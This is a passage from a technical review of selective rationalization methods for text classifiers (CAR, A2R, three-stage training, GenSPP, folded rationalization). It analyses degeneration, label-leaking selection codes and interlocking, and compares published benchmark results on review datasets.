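At test time there is no label to set the role, so Chang and colleagues always use the factual one. They run the positive-class selector with the label "positive" to find the praise in a review, and the negative-class selector with the label "negative" to find the complaints. One of the two labels is always wrong, and the selector that receives it was not trained on that combination of text and label. They argue that both roles lead to the same selection strategy once training reaches equilibrium, and that the factual role has had more exposure to the right words. This argument is weaker if training stops before equilibrium, which it is not guaranteed to reach.

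Unlike RNP, CAR produces two rationales and no predicted label, so *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization (2023)* leaves its accuracy blank in comparisons. Chang and colleagues suggest using CAR to explain an existing classifier, with the classifier's prediction in place of the label. The rationale would then show evidence for the predicted class, but the classifier would have read the full text, so there would be no guarantee that the unselected words had no effect on the prediction.

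Scoring also depends on the true label, because Chang and colleagues compare the factual rationale with the human annotations, and only the true label determines which of the two rationales is factual. RNP selects its one rationale without using the true label.

### Why the comma is matched and "great" is not

Chang and colleagues analyze the game using a bag-of-words representation, which records only which words occur in a text. They assume that, within each class, words occur independently of one another and the selectors pick them independently.

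A selector can pick a word only from texts that contain it, so the word's frequency in the texts limits its frequency in the rationales. Let p_f(w) be the share of factual rationales that contain word w, and P(w | Y=0) the share of negative reviews that contain it. The first part of their theorem gives the opposing selector's best response:

p_c(w) = min{ p_f(w), P(w | Y=0) }.

The counterfactual selector picks a word exactly as often as the factual selector does, unless too few negative reviews contain it. Suppose that "great" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, and that a comma appears in 95% of both. The table shows what happens if the factual selector picks only "great" or only the comma, whenever it appears.

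| Word | Share of factual rationales | Most the opposing selector can reach | Its best response | Factual selector's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
| "great" | 40% | 5% | 5% | 0.59 |

The comma is equally common in both kinds of rationale, so the discriminator can do no better than chance, and the same would be true at any other shared rate up to 95%. A rationale with "great" comes from a positive review with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 0.89, and an empty one with probability 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95) = 0.39. The factual selector's average reward is 0.4 × 0.89 + 0.6 × 0.39, or about 0.59. The comma also uses more of the length limit, adding 0.95 words to the average rationale, while "great" adds only 0.40.

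The second part of the theorem concerns which words the factual selector should keep. Keeping "great" in 20% of positive reviews would raise the reward only to 0.53, so keeping the second half of its occurrences adds more to the reward than keeping the first. Because the reward curves upward, the best strategy under a length limit is to keep some words whenever they appear and drop the others entirely, with at most one exception. The kept words are all more common in the selector's own class. Together they maximize what the authors call class-wise mutual information, the part of the mutual information that belongs to one class.

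This second result needs a length limit so tight that the words typical of the class would exceed it on their own. Under a looser limit, the proof allows the selector to keep words like the comma, because they neither raise nor lower its reward. But the penalty that Chang and colleagues use in training also applies to selections that are too short, so the selector has to add filler when a review contains little evidence. They report an aroma example where the counterfactual selection included other passages for this reason.

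### "Will not suffer from degeneration"

Chang and colleagues conclude from this analysis that CAR "will not suffer from degeneration". The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab promises "No cop-out rationales" in *Class-wise rationalization*, an article about the method. The theorem supports this for single words, but a code can also consist of combinations of words or of positions, and the theorem's assumptions leave out both.

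Suppose every review contains a comma and a full stop, and the factual selector keeps exactly one of them, each half of the time. An opposing selector that decides on each mark independently, as the theorem assumes, can match both frequencies, but half of its rationales will then contain both marks or neither, and the discriminator can use this difference. The factual selector earns at least 0.67 whatever rates the opposing selector uses, which is more than it earned from "great".

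This code fails against an opposing selector that can coordinate its choices. Negative reviews contain both marks too, so the opposing selector can also send exactly one mark each time, and the reward falls back to 0.5. The same reasoning applies to the first-word code, because the opposing selector can copy the position, leaving only a difference in the words themselves. The competition can therefore defeat many codes that the theorem does not cover, if the opposing selector is as capable as the factual one and training brings it to the right response. CAR's two roles share a network, which helps keep them equally capable. However, CAR's training objective includes a continuity penalty that encourages the selector to pick neighboring words together, which conflicts with the assumption of independent selection.

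Some patterns get past even a perfect opponent. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, object that CAR's theorem assumes independent features, considers them one at a time without context, and gives no measure of how informative the selected features are. They construct an example with two classes of seven images:

- In class A, six images show one fruit each, all different, and the seventh shows six different fish.
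- In class B, six images show one of those fish each, and the seventh shows all six fruits.

Each fruit appears in one image of each class, so no particular fruit indicates the class. But the selector for class A can show some fruit in six of its seven images, while the opposing selector can do so in only one of seven, so fruit works as a signal for class A. A user who sees only a pear still learns nothing about the class from the pear itself, though having any fruit at all is arguably a real difference between most of these images.

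Wäldchen and colleagues measure this imbalance by a number κ, which is 6 here. Let ε_c be the classifier's failure rate on features from the cooperating selector, and ε_s the rate at which the opposing selector makes it choose the wrong class. For balanced classes and an equally capable opponent, they prove that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s),

where precision is the chance that another text or image with the same selected feature has the same class. In the fruit example both error rates are 1/7 and the bound is 0.36, while the true precision is 0.5. With the same error rates and κ = 1, the bound would be 0.71. Low error rates are therefore good evidence only if κ is small, and Wäldchen and colleagues say that they cannot currently confirm this for a given dataset.

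They also deliberately provoked a code, a test that the CAR paper lacks. Using census data, they trained a classifier to accept only men. A selector could show it one of 12 features per person and was penalized for showing "sex". When they trained without regard to the opposing selector, the cooperating selector showed education for men and working hours for women, and the classifier inferred the sex from the choice. When training required resistance to the opposing selector, the cooperating selector showed "sex" despite the same penalty. A much larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance. The result is strong evidence that competition can prevent a simple code. It is weaker evidence about selecting phrases from a long review, because it comes from a related design in which each selection was a single feature.

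### What the true label adds to the risk

CAR's selector receives the true label in training, unlike RNP's. Jethani and colleagues prove that explanations made with the true label can predict it better than the full input does, and that explanations made without the label cannot do so on average. Even on reviews with no evidence either way, CAR's selector could use the first-word code to let the discriminator separate the classes perfectly.

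A code can form even more easily in CAR than with Yu and colleagues' introspective selector, because that selector had to work from a predicted label, while CAR's roles reveal the true label during training. CAR's only protection is that the opposing role loses reward whenever the discriminator recognizes the code, so that protection depends on how well training keeps the two roles in balance. At test time the role is always factual, so a code that depends on the role can no longer reveal the true label. It would instead give the user the same useless word as evidence for a class in every review.

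Chang and colleagues don't measure how often codes occur, predict the label from masks alone, or check what the unselected words reveal. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for a comparison with a version of RNP that has class-specific selectors but no competition between factual and counterfactual roles. After the authors replied, the reviewer was still "not quite convinced" that this version would degenerate. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of any improvement over RNP comes from the competition and how much from selecting for one class at a time. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization (2025)*, which also uses attacks that seek opposite-label rationales, cites a 2022 argument that some of the proposed repairs are not guaranteed to prevent degeneration.

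### Agreement with human annotations

The second baseline is a post-hoc method. It takes a fixed full-input model and trains a selector for each class to raise the model's score for that class. The table gives rationale F1 with about 10% of the words selected.

| Dataset | RNP | Post-hoc | CAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.9 |
| Beer, aroma | 57.3 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Beer, palate | 47.5 | 29.4 | 50.9 |
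| Hotel, location | 48.6 | 31.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel, service | 39.1 | 30.3 | 41.1 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 33.0 | 23.3 | 33.9 |

CAR beats RNP on five of the six datasets, but by only 0.9 to 3.7 points. It loses by 17.2 points on aroma, so its average over all six is lower than RNP's.

These are also best-case scores. For each method, Chang and colleagues tried five values of each hyperparameter and, among the results with sparsity within two percentage points of the target, reported the best one on the annotated test set. They had too few annotated reviews to keep a separate set for choosing hyperparameters. Every method had this advantage, so it doesn't obviously favor CAR, but methods that are more sensitive to their hyperparameters gain more from it. They also don't report how much the scores vary across repeated runs, and leads of one or two points could easily be noise.

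Chang and colleagues attribute the aroma result to the annotations, which often contain both praise and criticism. CAR selects evidence for only one class, so it leaves out part of the annotated text. To reach the target length, it sometimes adds words with the right sentiment about other aspects. Only 50.3% of CAR's selected words were in the annotated aroma passages, compared with 70.5% of RNP's, which fits the second part of this explanation well. The game does not require selected words to be about aroma, and a compliment about the taste is useful to the factual selector if it is more common in reviews with a high aroma score.

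Mixed annotations are probably not the whole story. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, started from CAR, which had worked particularly well in their preliminary tests. They trained its classifier to respond to a rationale much as it responds to the full text. Rationale F1 on aroma rose from 40.1 to 54.3, with slightly more words selected and the same annotations, though this was still below RNP's 57.3. (Their table lists CAR at 31.2 on hotel cleanliness, but the original figure is 33.9, just above their own 33.7.)

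The Amazon experiment is a better test of selecting for each class. Chang and colleagues looked for book and electronics reviews with sections headed "pros:" and "cons:", and treated the first 100 tokens of each section as the annotation. They trained on reviews with two or four stars because these are more likely to be mixed, and aimed to select 20% of the words. For factual rationales, CAR's F1 was 43.6 on books and 46.4 on electronics, compared with 29.5 and 31.3 for RNP and 39.8 and 38.8 for the post-hoc method. CAR's lead over RNP is much larger here than on beer and hotels. The post-hoc method also scored well above RNP, which suggests that selecting for a known class accounts for a good part of CAR's lead.

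The post-hoc method had a higher F1 than CAR for counterfactual rationales, with 47.4 against 31.5 on books and 30.7 against 23.1 on electronics. It selected more of the text (27.9% of the words on books, against CAR's 15.2%), which raised its recall. CAR was slightly more precise, at 72.2% against 70.2% on books and 76.4% against 72.6% on electronics.

### What readers could guess

Chang and colleagues also hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make guesses about reviews with every unselected word blocked out. For the Amazon reviews, they guessed only the sentiment. On books, they were right for 91% of CAR's factual rationales and 81% of RNP's, and on electronics for 88% and 79%. For beer and hotels, they had to guess both the sentiment and the aspect, so there were six options and random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The table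 shows the percentage of correct guesses for factual rationales.

| Dataset | Both correct, RNP | Both correct, CAR | Sentiment, RNP | Sentiment, CAR | Aspect, RNP | Aspect, CAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 54 | 59 | 72 | 85 | 72 | 72 |
| Beer, aroma | 57 | 42 | 72 | 81 | 70 | 48 |
| Beer, palate | 50 | 68 | 61 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Hotel, location | 66 | 74 | 78 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
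| Hotel, service | 71 | 78 | 87 | 93 | 81 | 84 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 40 | 52 | 88 | 96 | 42 | 52 |

On beer reviews, CAR's advantage comes entirely from sentiment. With CAR, readers identified the aspect no more often than with RNP, and much less often for aroma, which supports the view that CAR was selecting opinions about other aspects. Each figure is based on 100 reviews, so a five-point gap is well within sampling error, while the 18-point gap on palate probably is not. Another NeurIPS reviewer argued that such a small sample needs strong agreement between readers, but the paper doesn't report how well they agreed.

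The high sentiment scores are also partly built in, because a selector that looks for praise in a positive review will tend to find text that sounds positive. The counterfactual rationales show how far this can go. Readers who saw only these guessed the wrong sentiment for 59% to 69% of the beer reviews. They guessed both the opposite sentiment and the right aspect for 41% of appearance reviews, 13% of aroma and 43% of palate. (The paper's main chart has 58%, 17% and 51%, but these match the appendix's scores for the aspect alone.)

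In one beer review with a positive appearance score, the factual rationale was "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". The counterfactual rationale was "really light body like water", which sounds like a complaint about how the beer looks, but the reviewer was describing how it feels in the mouth.

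## Two networks that lock each other into the wrong sentence

The complement predictor and CAR's competing selectors both address communication codes, not interlocking. Yu and colleagues attribute interlocking to the shape of the training loss. Their remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor that receives a weighted version of the whole text.

### The payoff table

Their example is a two-sentence review from which the selector keeps one sentence. Sentence 1 is the better evidence. The predictor has become fitted to one of the sentences, and the table gives the loss for each combination of selected sentence and fitted sentence. The numbers are only illustrative.

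| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both networks to settle on sentence 1. If they settle on sentence 2 instead, their loss is 2, and it rises to 10 if only the selector switches and to 20 if only the predictor does. Neither network can reduce the loss on its own, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, as is the better pair.

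### Why the loss is concave

Let p be the probability that the selector keeps sentence 1. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is an average of its losses on the two sentences, so it is a straight line in p:

- fitted to sentence 1: 1 · p + 20 · (1 − p) = 20 − 19p
- fitted to sentence 2: 10 · p + 2 · (1 − p) = 2 + 8p

If the predictor adapts to each value of p, the loss is the smaller of the two, min(20 − 19p, 2 + 8p).

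| p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best loss | 2 | 2.8 | 6 | 7.33 | 2.9 | 1 |

Small steps that each lower the loss cannot move the selector away from p = 0, because keeping sentence 1 more often lowers the loss only once the selector already keeps it in more than two thirds of the reviews.

The general theorem works the same way. Let π be a selection policy, θ the predictor's parameters, L(π, θ) the expected loss and L*(π) the loss with the best predictor for π. Suppose the selector follows policy π₁ with probability β and π₂ otherwise, and θ* is the best predictor for this mixture. Then

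L*(mixture) = β L(π₁, θ*) + (1 − β) L(π₂, θ*) ≥ β L*(π₁) + (1 − β) L*(π₂).

The equality holds because the loss is linear in the selection probabilities. The inequality holds because θ* cannot have a lower loss on either policy than that policy's own best predictor. L* is therefore concave, meaning that one predictor shared by two policies does no better than a separate optimal predictor for each.

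### When a bad corner is a trap

A concave curve can have a bad corner like the one at p = 0, but it need not, since a straight line is also concave. The example has one because the table contains only two predictors, each bad at one sentence.

A real network may be able to learn both. It can tell which sentence it has received, because the dropped sentence leaves zeros in its place. An unlimited predictor would therefore reach a loss of 1 on sentence 1 and 2 on sentence 2. If the selector ignores the text when it chooses, so that the choice carries no information, the best loss is

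p · 1 + (1 − p) · 2 = 2 − p.

This line falls from p = 0 to p = 1, so the bad corner is not a minimum. It would be one only if every predictor that is optimal on sentence 2 had at least as high a loss on sentence 1 as on sentence 2. A network too small to learn both sentences could meet that condition. In an intermediate case, adding a third predictor with a loss of 3 on each sentence would keep the trap but lower the peak from 7.33 to 3.

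Slow learning can also create a trap, and this is closer to Yu and colleagues' verbal description of interlocking. Their theorem assumes that the predictor adapts fully to every change in the selector, but in training the selector's gradient comes from the current predictor. At p = 0, the predictor has never received sentence 1, so its loss on that sentence may be 10 even if it could easily learn to reduce it to 1. The selector's loss then follows the line 2 + 8p instead of 2 − p. To escape, the selector has to keep selecting sentence 1 occasionally, and the predictor has to learn from those cases before the selector stops producing them. The theorem doesn't cover how fast the two networks learn relative to each other or how much the selector explores. Some later methods force the selector to explore.

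An experiment with images supports the slow-learning explanation. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, combined five small pictures into a mosaic. One showed a car, a plane or a bird and determined the label, while the other four came from unrelated classes. They fixed the selector so that it gave the right picture a weight of α, and trained only the classifier. With hard selection, where the classifier receives one picture at a time, a share 1 − α of its inputs carry no information about the label. Even an ideal classifier's loss cannot fall below (1 − α) log 3, a bound that again falls linearly as the right picture gets more weight. But when α was small, the classifier hardly improved during training, so a selector would have had little to learn from it. When they trained both networks together, the hard selector often confidently chose the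 wrong picture.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, attribute interlocking to the rounding that turns the selector's scores into zeros and ones. The predictor changes a little with every training step, but the mask can stay the same for many steps while the predictor overfits to it. This explanation also depends on how quickly each part changes, and it would apply even to a predictor with plenty of capacity.

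If the selector does use the text, the loss can curve even with an unlimited predictor. For example, the first-word code has a mirror image, which keeps the last word for negative reviews and the first for positive ones. Each code has a loss of zero. If the selector chooses between them at random for each review, the position of the word gives no information about the label, and with balanced classes and uninformative words the loss is one bit. This creates a barrier between the two codes, which are equally useless as explanations.

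### Soft attention beside hard selection

A2R starts from the observation that attention models do not have to commit to one sentence. They multiply each sentence by a weight between 0 and 1, so a predictor fitted mainly to sentence 2 still receives some of sentence 1 and can learn from it. Since attention weights exclude nothing, A2R uses the attention model only for training and relies on hard selection for the final prediction:

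1. The selector assigns attention weights α(X), which add up to one.
2. The same weights serve as the probabilities for drawing the mask M. In the version that selects several words or sentences, the mask keeps a preset share of them, those with the largest weights.
3. The rationale predictor receives only M × X, as in RNP.
4. The attention predictor receives the whole text, weighted by α(X).

Let L_r and L_a be the cross-entropies of the rationale predictor and the attention predictor. A third term, L_JS, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their outputs. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two predicted distributions from their midpoint and is zero when the distributions are identical.

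- The rationale predictor minimizes L_r + λ L_JS.
- The selector and the attention predictor minimize L_a + λ L_JS.

The selector receives gradients only through the attention predictor, from that predictor's loss and from its disagreement with the rationale predictor. Yu and colleagues block gradients from the rationale predictor to the selector because the gradient of the rationale predictor's loss, L_r, requires sampling masks and is much less stable. After training they discard the attention predictor, so the final prediction comes from the selected words alone.

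They argue that the selector's loss then lies between two curves. When λ = 0, it is the attention loss. In their two-sentence drawing, this loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but its lowest point is at a mixture that gives the worse sentence more weight. Raising λ moves the loss toward the hard-selection curve, where committing to sentence 1 is best. They expect an intermediate value to give a curve with no trap and the right minimum. This argument rests on the drawing, since their theorems cover each curve separately and don't cover the combined objective.

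A2R was not designed to prevent codes, and its objective doesn't penalize them. With the first-word code, both predictors can predict the label and agree, so L_r, L_a and L_JS are all zero. The attention predictor may make a code less necessary, because it can also learn from the full text. Yu and colleagues suggest that the soft branch makes selections more interpretable, but they don't test for codes.

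### What makes the attention loss convex

The convexity theorem has three conditions:

1. For every predictor, the loss L_a is μ-strongly convex in the attention weights, which means that it curves upward at least as much as a parabola with curvature μ.
2. A predictor tuned to attention weights α′ but given weights α has a loss at most (l/2) · E‖α − α′‖² above that of the best predictor for α.
3. μ is at least as large as l.

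Hard selection averages the losses on different sentences, while attention averages the sentences before the predictor receives them. With attention, the upward curvature in the first condition can therefore offset the downward curvature from specialized predictors. The second condition limits how much specialization increases the loss, and the third ensures that the upward curvature is larger than the downward curvature.

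The first condition is too strong for ordinary networks. If the output layer's weights are all zero, the prediction is constant and the loss does not curve, so the condition fails for any positive μ. This problem can be fixed, because the proof uses the condition only for predictors that are optimal for some attention weights. But nobody has shown that trained networks meet even this weaker condition, and Yu and colleagues concede that some of the assumptions "may not be verifiable in practice".

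They therefore also prove convexity for the special case of an unlimited predictor and word vectors that all point in different directions. In that case, the predictor can recognize any word with a positive weight, however small. So it can recover the full text from any weighting that gives every word a positive weight, and the loss is the same for all such weightings.

In the two-sentence example, suppose that a predictor given both sentences can reach a loss of 0.5. The attention loss is then 2 if sentence 2 has all the weight, 1 if sentence 1 has all of it, and 0.5 everywhere in between. This function is convex, but it is flat where training takes place, so it does not push the selector toward the better sentence. With an unlimited predictor, hard selection has the useful slope (its loss is 2 − p), and any guidance in A2R has to come from the term that links the two predictors. The case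 for A2R is stronger when the predictors are limited or slow to learn.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy observed a similar weakness in soft attention on their mosaics. The classifier's loss eventually fell to zero for moderately large values of α, so a more certain selector could do little to reduce it. Selection improved quickly at first and then stalled, whereas under hard selection it started slowly and improved later. The trained soft models classified confidently but often did not clearly identify the picture that mattered. This uncertainty is a problem for A2R too, because its final prediction depends on a hard mask.

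The implementation also differs from the theorem, where the weights apply directly to the input. In the experiments, a recurrent network first processes the entire review in both directions, and the weights apply to its internal state at each position. The state at the first sentence can contain information about the last, so a sentence can get a high weight without being the evidence itself.

### A predictor fitted to first sentences

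To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review for 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then added an untrained selector and trained the whole model as usual, selecting one sentence per review. First sentences are mostly about appearance. They contain the annotated words for aroma in only 0.5% of test reviews and for palate in only 0.2%, so a model that keeps choosing them for these aspects almost always selects the wrong sentence.

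| Aspect and epochs of pre-training | Accuracy, RNP | Accuracy, A2R | Rationale F1, RNP | Rationale F1, A2R | First sentence selected, RNP | First sentence selected, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Aroma, 15 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 49.3 | 51.7 | 31.2% | 35.7% |
| Aroma, 20 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3 | 82.8 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 63.9% | 27.5% |
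| Palate, 15 | 77.1 | 80.9 | 1.3 | 27.7 | 83.1% | 58.0% |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 97.0% |

RNP seems to have interlocked. After 20 epochs of pre-training on palate, it chose the first sentence in every review, and its accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 83.8% under normal training. Better evidence was available and would have lowered the loss, but the model never switched to it.

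A2R recovered in several cases where RNP did not. Its largest advantage was 40 F1 points, on palate after 10 epochs. On aroma after 15 epochs, it was only 2.4 points ahead and selected the first sentence slightly more often than RNP did. On palate after 20 epochs, both models failed completely.

Yu and colleagues investigated this last failure by setting λ to zero, so that only the attention loss trained the selector. This version should not interlock under their theory, but it still chose the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews, with an F1 of 2.2. They suggest that the predictor's gradients may have saturated, which happens when a network is so confident that its output barely responds to changes in the input.

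If so, A2R's failure isn't evidence against it as a remedy for interlocking. But saturation could also explain part of RNP's failure in the same test, since its predictor had the same pre-training. The test shows that a badly trained predictor can trap the selector, but not that the concave loss is the cause.

The comparison may also favor A2R slightly. Its two predictors share a recurrent network but have separate output layers, and the paper describes pre-training only for the rationale predictor. If the attention predictor's output layer was not pre-trained, the network that guides A2R's selector was less biased toward first sentences than RNP's predictor was. Liu and colleagues later reused this test for their model with a shared encoder.

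### A punctuation mark in the first sentence

In the second test, Yu and colleagues put a comma or a full stop at the start of every review. With probability α (a number they set, not an attention weight), a positive review received the comma and a negative review the full stop. Otherwise the marks were reversed. At α = 0.8, the mark alone predicts the label with 80% accuracy, which is less than a model can achieve with the right sentence. They hoped the mark would be easier to learn and would draw the selector to the first sentence before the predictor had learned to use anything better.

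| Aspect and α | Accuracy, RNP | Accuracy, A2R | Rationale F1, RNP | Rationale F1, A2R | First sentence selected, RNP | First sentence selected, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 0.7 | 84.7 | 85.5 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| Aroma, 0.75 | 84.4 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 60.5 | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| Aroma, 0.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 3.4 | 53.2 | 99.9% | 29.8% |
| Palate, 0.7 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 47.3 | 50.1 | 24.3% | 18.8% |
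| Palate, 0.75 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 0.6 | 47.9 | 100.0% | 22.0% |
| Palate, 0.8 | 82.0 | 83.6 | 0.6 | 43.5 | 100.0% | 29.6% |

On palate, RNP chose the first sentence in a quarter of reviews when α was 0.7 and in all of them when α was 0.75. One would expect such a sudden switch from a loss with two competing minima. A2R declined gradually and avoided the collapse in every setting, which is the best evidence for the method.

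The selection scores in the table come from test reviews without the added marks, but RNP still chose the first sentence, so its selector had learned to prefer that position whether or not the mark was present. The results are similar when the marks are added to the test reviews too. At α = 0.8 on palate, the F1 scores are then 0.6 for RNP and 38.6 for A2R.

However, the wrong sentence is a better choice here than the design suggests. Besides the mark, the first sentence contains an opinion about appearance, which predicts the other ratings fairly well. In the pre-training test, first sentences alone gave 75.6% accuracy on palate. At α = 0.8, RNP selected almost nothing but first sentences, yet it reached 82.0% on palate and 83.3% on aroma, only 1.8 and 0.9 points below its results on ordinary reviews. The test therefore combines interlocking with a choice between two almost equally useful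 sources of information. Still, A2R's higher accuracy at α = 0.8 suggests that RNP had settled on the slightly worse one.

### Ordinary beer and film reviews

On beer reviews without any planted problem, A2R had the highest rationale F1 on all three aspects. The table includes the 2019 model with the complement predictor, as well as HardKuma, which draws each word's mask value from a continuous distribution with extra probability on exactly 0 and 1.

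| Model | F1, appearance | F1, aroma | F1, palate | Accuracy, palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| RNP + complement predictor | 68.2 | 66.7 | 50.3 | 83.9 |
| HardKuma | 71.5 | 68.1 | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| A2R | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 84.0 |

A2R beats RNP by 4.1 points on aroma and 7.0 on palate. These gains are large compared with A2R's standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, although the paper gives no deviations for the baselines. Yu and colleagues chose settings and final models by accuracy on a separate development set, which is cleaner than the CAR paper's procedure of picking the best result on the annotated test set.

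They attribute A2R's gains on aroma and palate to interlocking because of how RNP behaved during training. On both aspects, RNP chose sentences about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews for the first seven epochs. On palate, it also chose aroma sentences in more than 20% of reviews for the first six. They saw nothing comparable on appearance, where A2R brought no real gain. In one review, the palate sentence calls the beer "thick and chewy like a stout should be", but RNP selected the overall verdict.

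This pattern fits interlocking, but correlated ratings explain it about as well. An interlocked model's choice should give it a higher loss, but on palate RNP's accuracy was only 0.2 points below A2R's. If the overall verdict predicts the palate rating almost as well as the palate sentence does, a selector can come to choose the verdict without interlocking. Accuracy is a coarse measure, so comparing the two models' cross-entropies would be a better check.

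Film reviews are harder. They average 775 words, and annotators marked about 145 of those in nine separate pieces, many of which would reveal the verdict on their own. The training set had only 1,600 reviews. A2R's rationale F1 was 34.9, compared with 24.1 for RNP, 28.0 for the model with the complement predictor and 32.2 for an RNP built on BERT. A2R's precision and recall were both more than 10 points higher than RNP's. The paper gives no accuracy for this dataset, so we can't tell whether RNP was stuck at a higher loss.

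All these runs used λ = 1, and A2R performed reasonably well for values from about 0.1 to 2. In theory, it should work better to start with a small λ, so that the soft branch can find a good region, and raise it later to enforce agreement with hard selection. Yu and colleagues tried this, raising λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs. Results were slightly worse in almost every setting, with a small gain only on palate with the punctuation mark at 0.8. They call the attempt preliminary, but the result is still awkward because Vashisht and Ramaswamy found that soft attention helps most early in training and hard selection later, and they propose a hybrid for that reason.

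### Training the two networks apart

Li, Antognini and Faltings (2022), in *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, object that A2R cannot guarantee an escape and that someone has to tune λ. They separate the networks instead. Their model selects five rationales per beer review, ideally one for each aspect, but receives only the overall label. Training has three stages:

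1. Both networks train together on cross-entropy plus a contrastive loss, which rewards rationales for the same aspect for being similar and those for different aspects for being distinct.
2. A new selector replaces the old one and trains on the contrastive loss alone, with the predictor frozen.
3. The selector is frozen and the predictor trains again.

The change of loss in stage 2 is essential. With a frozen predictor and the old cross-entropy, the selector's loss in the two-sentence example would remain the line 2 + 8p.

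Three-stage training raised the average F1 over the five aspects from 34.4 to 46.5 with short rationales and from 42.4 to 45.6 with long ones. Accuracy stayed about the same, so there is again little sign that the original model was stuck at a high loss. A version trained on the contrastive loss alone, without any labels, scored 36.1 with short rationales and 45.0 with long ones, so the contrastive loss can account for nearly all of the improvement with long rationales. Ruggeri and Signorelli add that the networks can still interlock in stage 1 and leave a poor predictor for the later stages.

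Their own method, GenSPP, keeps a population of selectors, freezes each one and trains a new predictor for it from scratch, so the old predictor no longer affects the comparison. A genetic algorithm then combines and randomly alters the selectors that scored best on both prediction and rationale length. In the two-sentence example, the loss would be 2 for sentence 2 and 1 for sentence 1, and the search could jump from one to the other without crossing the peak between them. GenSPP is slower, however. One run on short social media posts took about 78 minutes, compared with 4 for models trained by gradient descent.

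On those posts, which annotators had marked for hate speech, GenSPP's rationale F1 was 42.6, compared with 36.2 for the best of four other models. Its classification F1 was lower, at 69.7 against 73.9. Ruggeri and Signorelli say that earlier fixes, including A2R, only mitigate interlocking, but they did not include A2R in their comparison.

Another test began with a skewed selector, trained for ten epochs to select or drop the first word according to the label. GenSPP recovered to an F1 of 42.8, while the other models scored between 7.2 and 34.3. The comparison was uneven because only one selector in GenSPP's population started skewed and the others were random. In a harsher version, every selector began as a noisy copy of the skewed one, and after 100 generations classification F1 was 66.4 instead of 67.0.

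GenSPP also learned to select nothing from posts without hate speech. An empty rationale is a sensible explanation for these posts, since they contain nothing to highlight, but it means the predictor can infer the label just from the rationale being empty.

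## One encoder shared by selector and predictor

Three-stage training and GenSPP both protect the selector from a badly fitted predictor by separating the two networks. FR (folded rationalization), the 2022 model of Liu and colleagues, instead has them share an encoder, the part of a network that turns each word into a vector reflecting its context. The paper offers a proof that a predictor sharing the selector's encoder cannot classify reviews from meaningless words. The proof has gaps that sharing an encoder does not close, but FR selected better words than RNP on all six beer and hotel datasets. The paper also introduced a test that plants a communication code in the selector before joint training.

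### Two passes through one encoder

In RNP, each network has its own encoder, followed by a small output layer. FR keeps two output layers, both linear, but has only one encoder:

1. The encoder processes the full review X and produces a vector for each word.
2. The selector's linear layer turns each vector into a probability of keeping that word, and Gumbel-softmax draws the mask M.
3. The same encoder processes the rationale Z = M × X, in which zeros replace the dropped words.
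4. Max-pooling takes the largest value in each dimension over all positions, and the predictor's linear layer turns the result into a prediction.

The loss is the same as RNP's, with the usual penalties on length and fragmentation. The encoder in the main experiments is a one-layer GRU, a type of recurrent network, which runs over the review in both directions. Sharing it roughly halves the number of parameters.

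The two passes use the same weights, but the second pass starts again from the masked text, so no vector computed from the full review reaches the predictor. The guarantee of exclusion therefore applies to FR as much as to RNP.

### Why sharing might help

Liu and colleagues observed that RNP's predictor learns faster than its selector, so the predictor fits the poor words that the untrained selector picks. RNP's rationales usually improved when the predictor had a lower learning rate than the selector. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) later turned this effect into a separate method in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*. Sharing an encoder makes most of the two networks learn at the same speed.

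They also note that the selector has the full text but no labels, while the predictor has the labels but only the selected words. A review of l words has 2^l possible rationales, and an untrained selector is unlikely to find the good ones. They argue that the shared encoder, because it also processes full reviews, gives the predictor "a global view of all the rationale candidates" and makes it less likely to overfit to a few bad ones.

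FR never learns to classify full texts, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. In the first pass, the label affects the encoder only through the mask, so the encoder learns to produce masks that lower the loss, even if those masks work as a code.

### The proof

The proof begins with a definition. A token t is uninformative for a text X if

P(Y|X_s) = P(Y|X_s, t) for every subset X_s of X.

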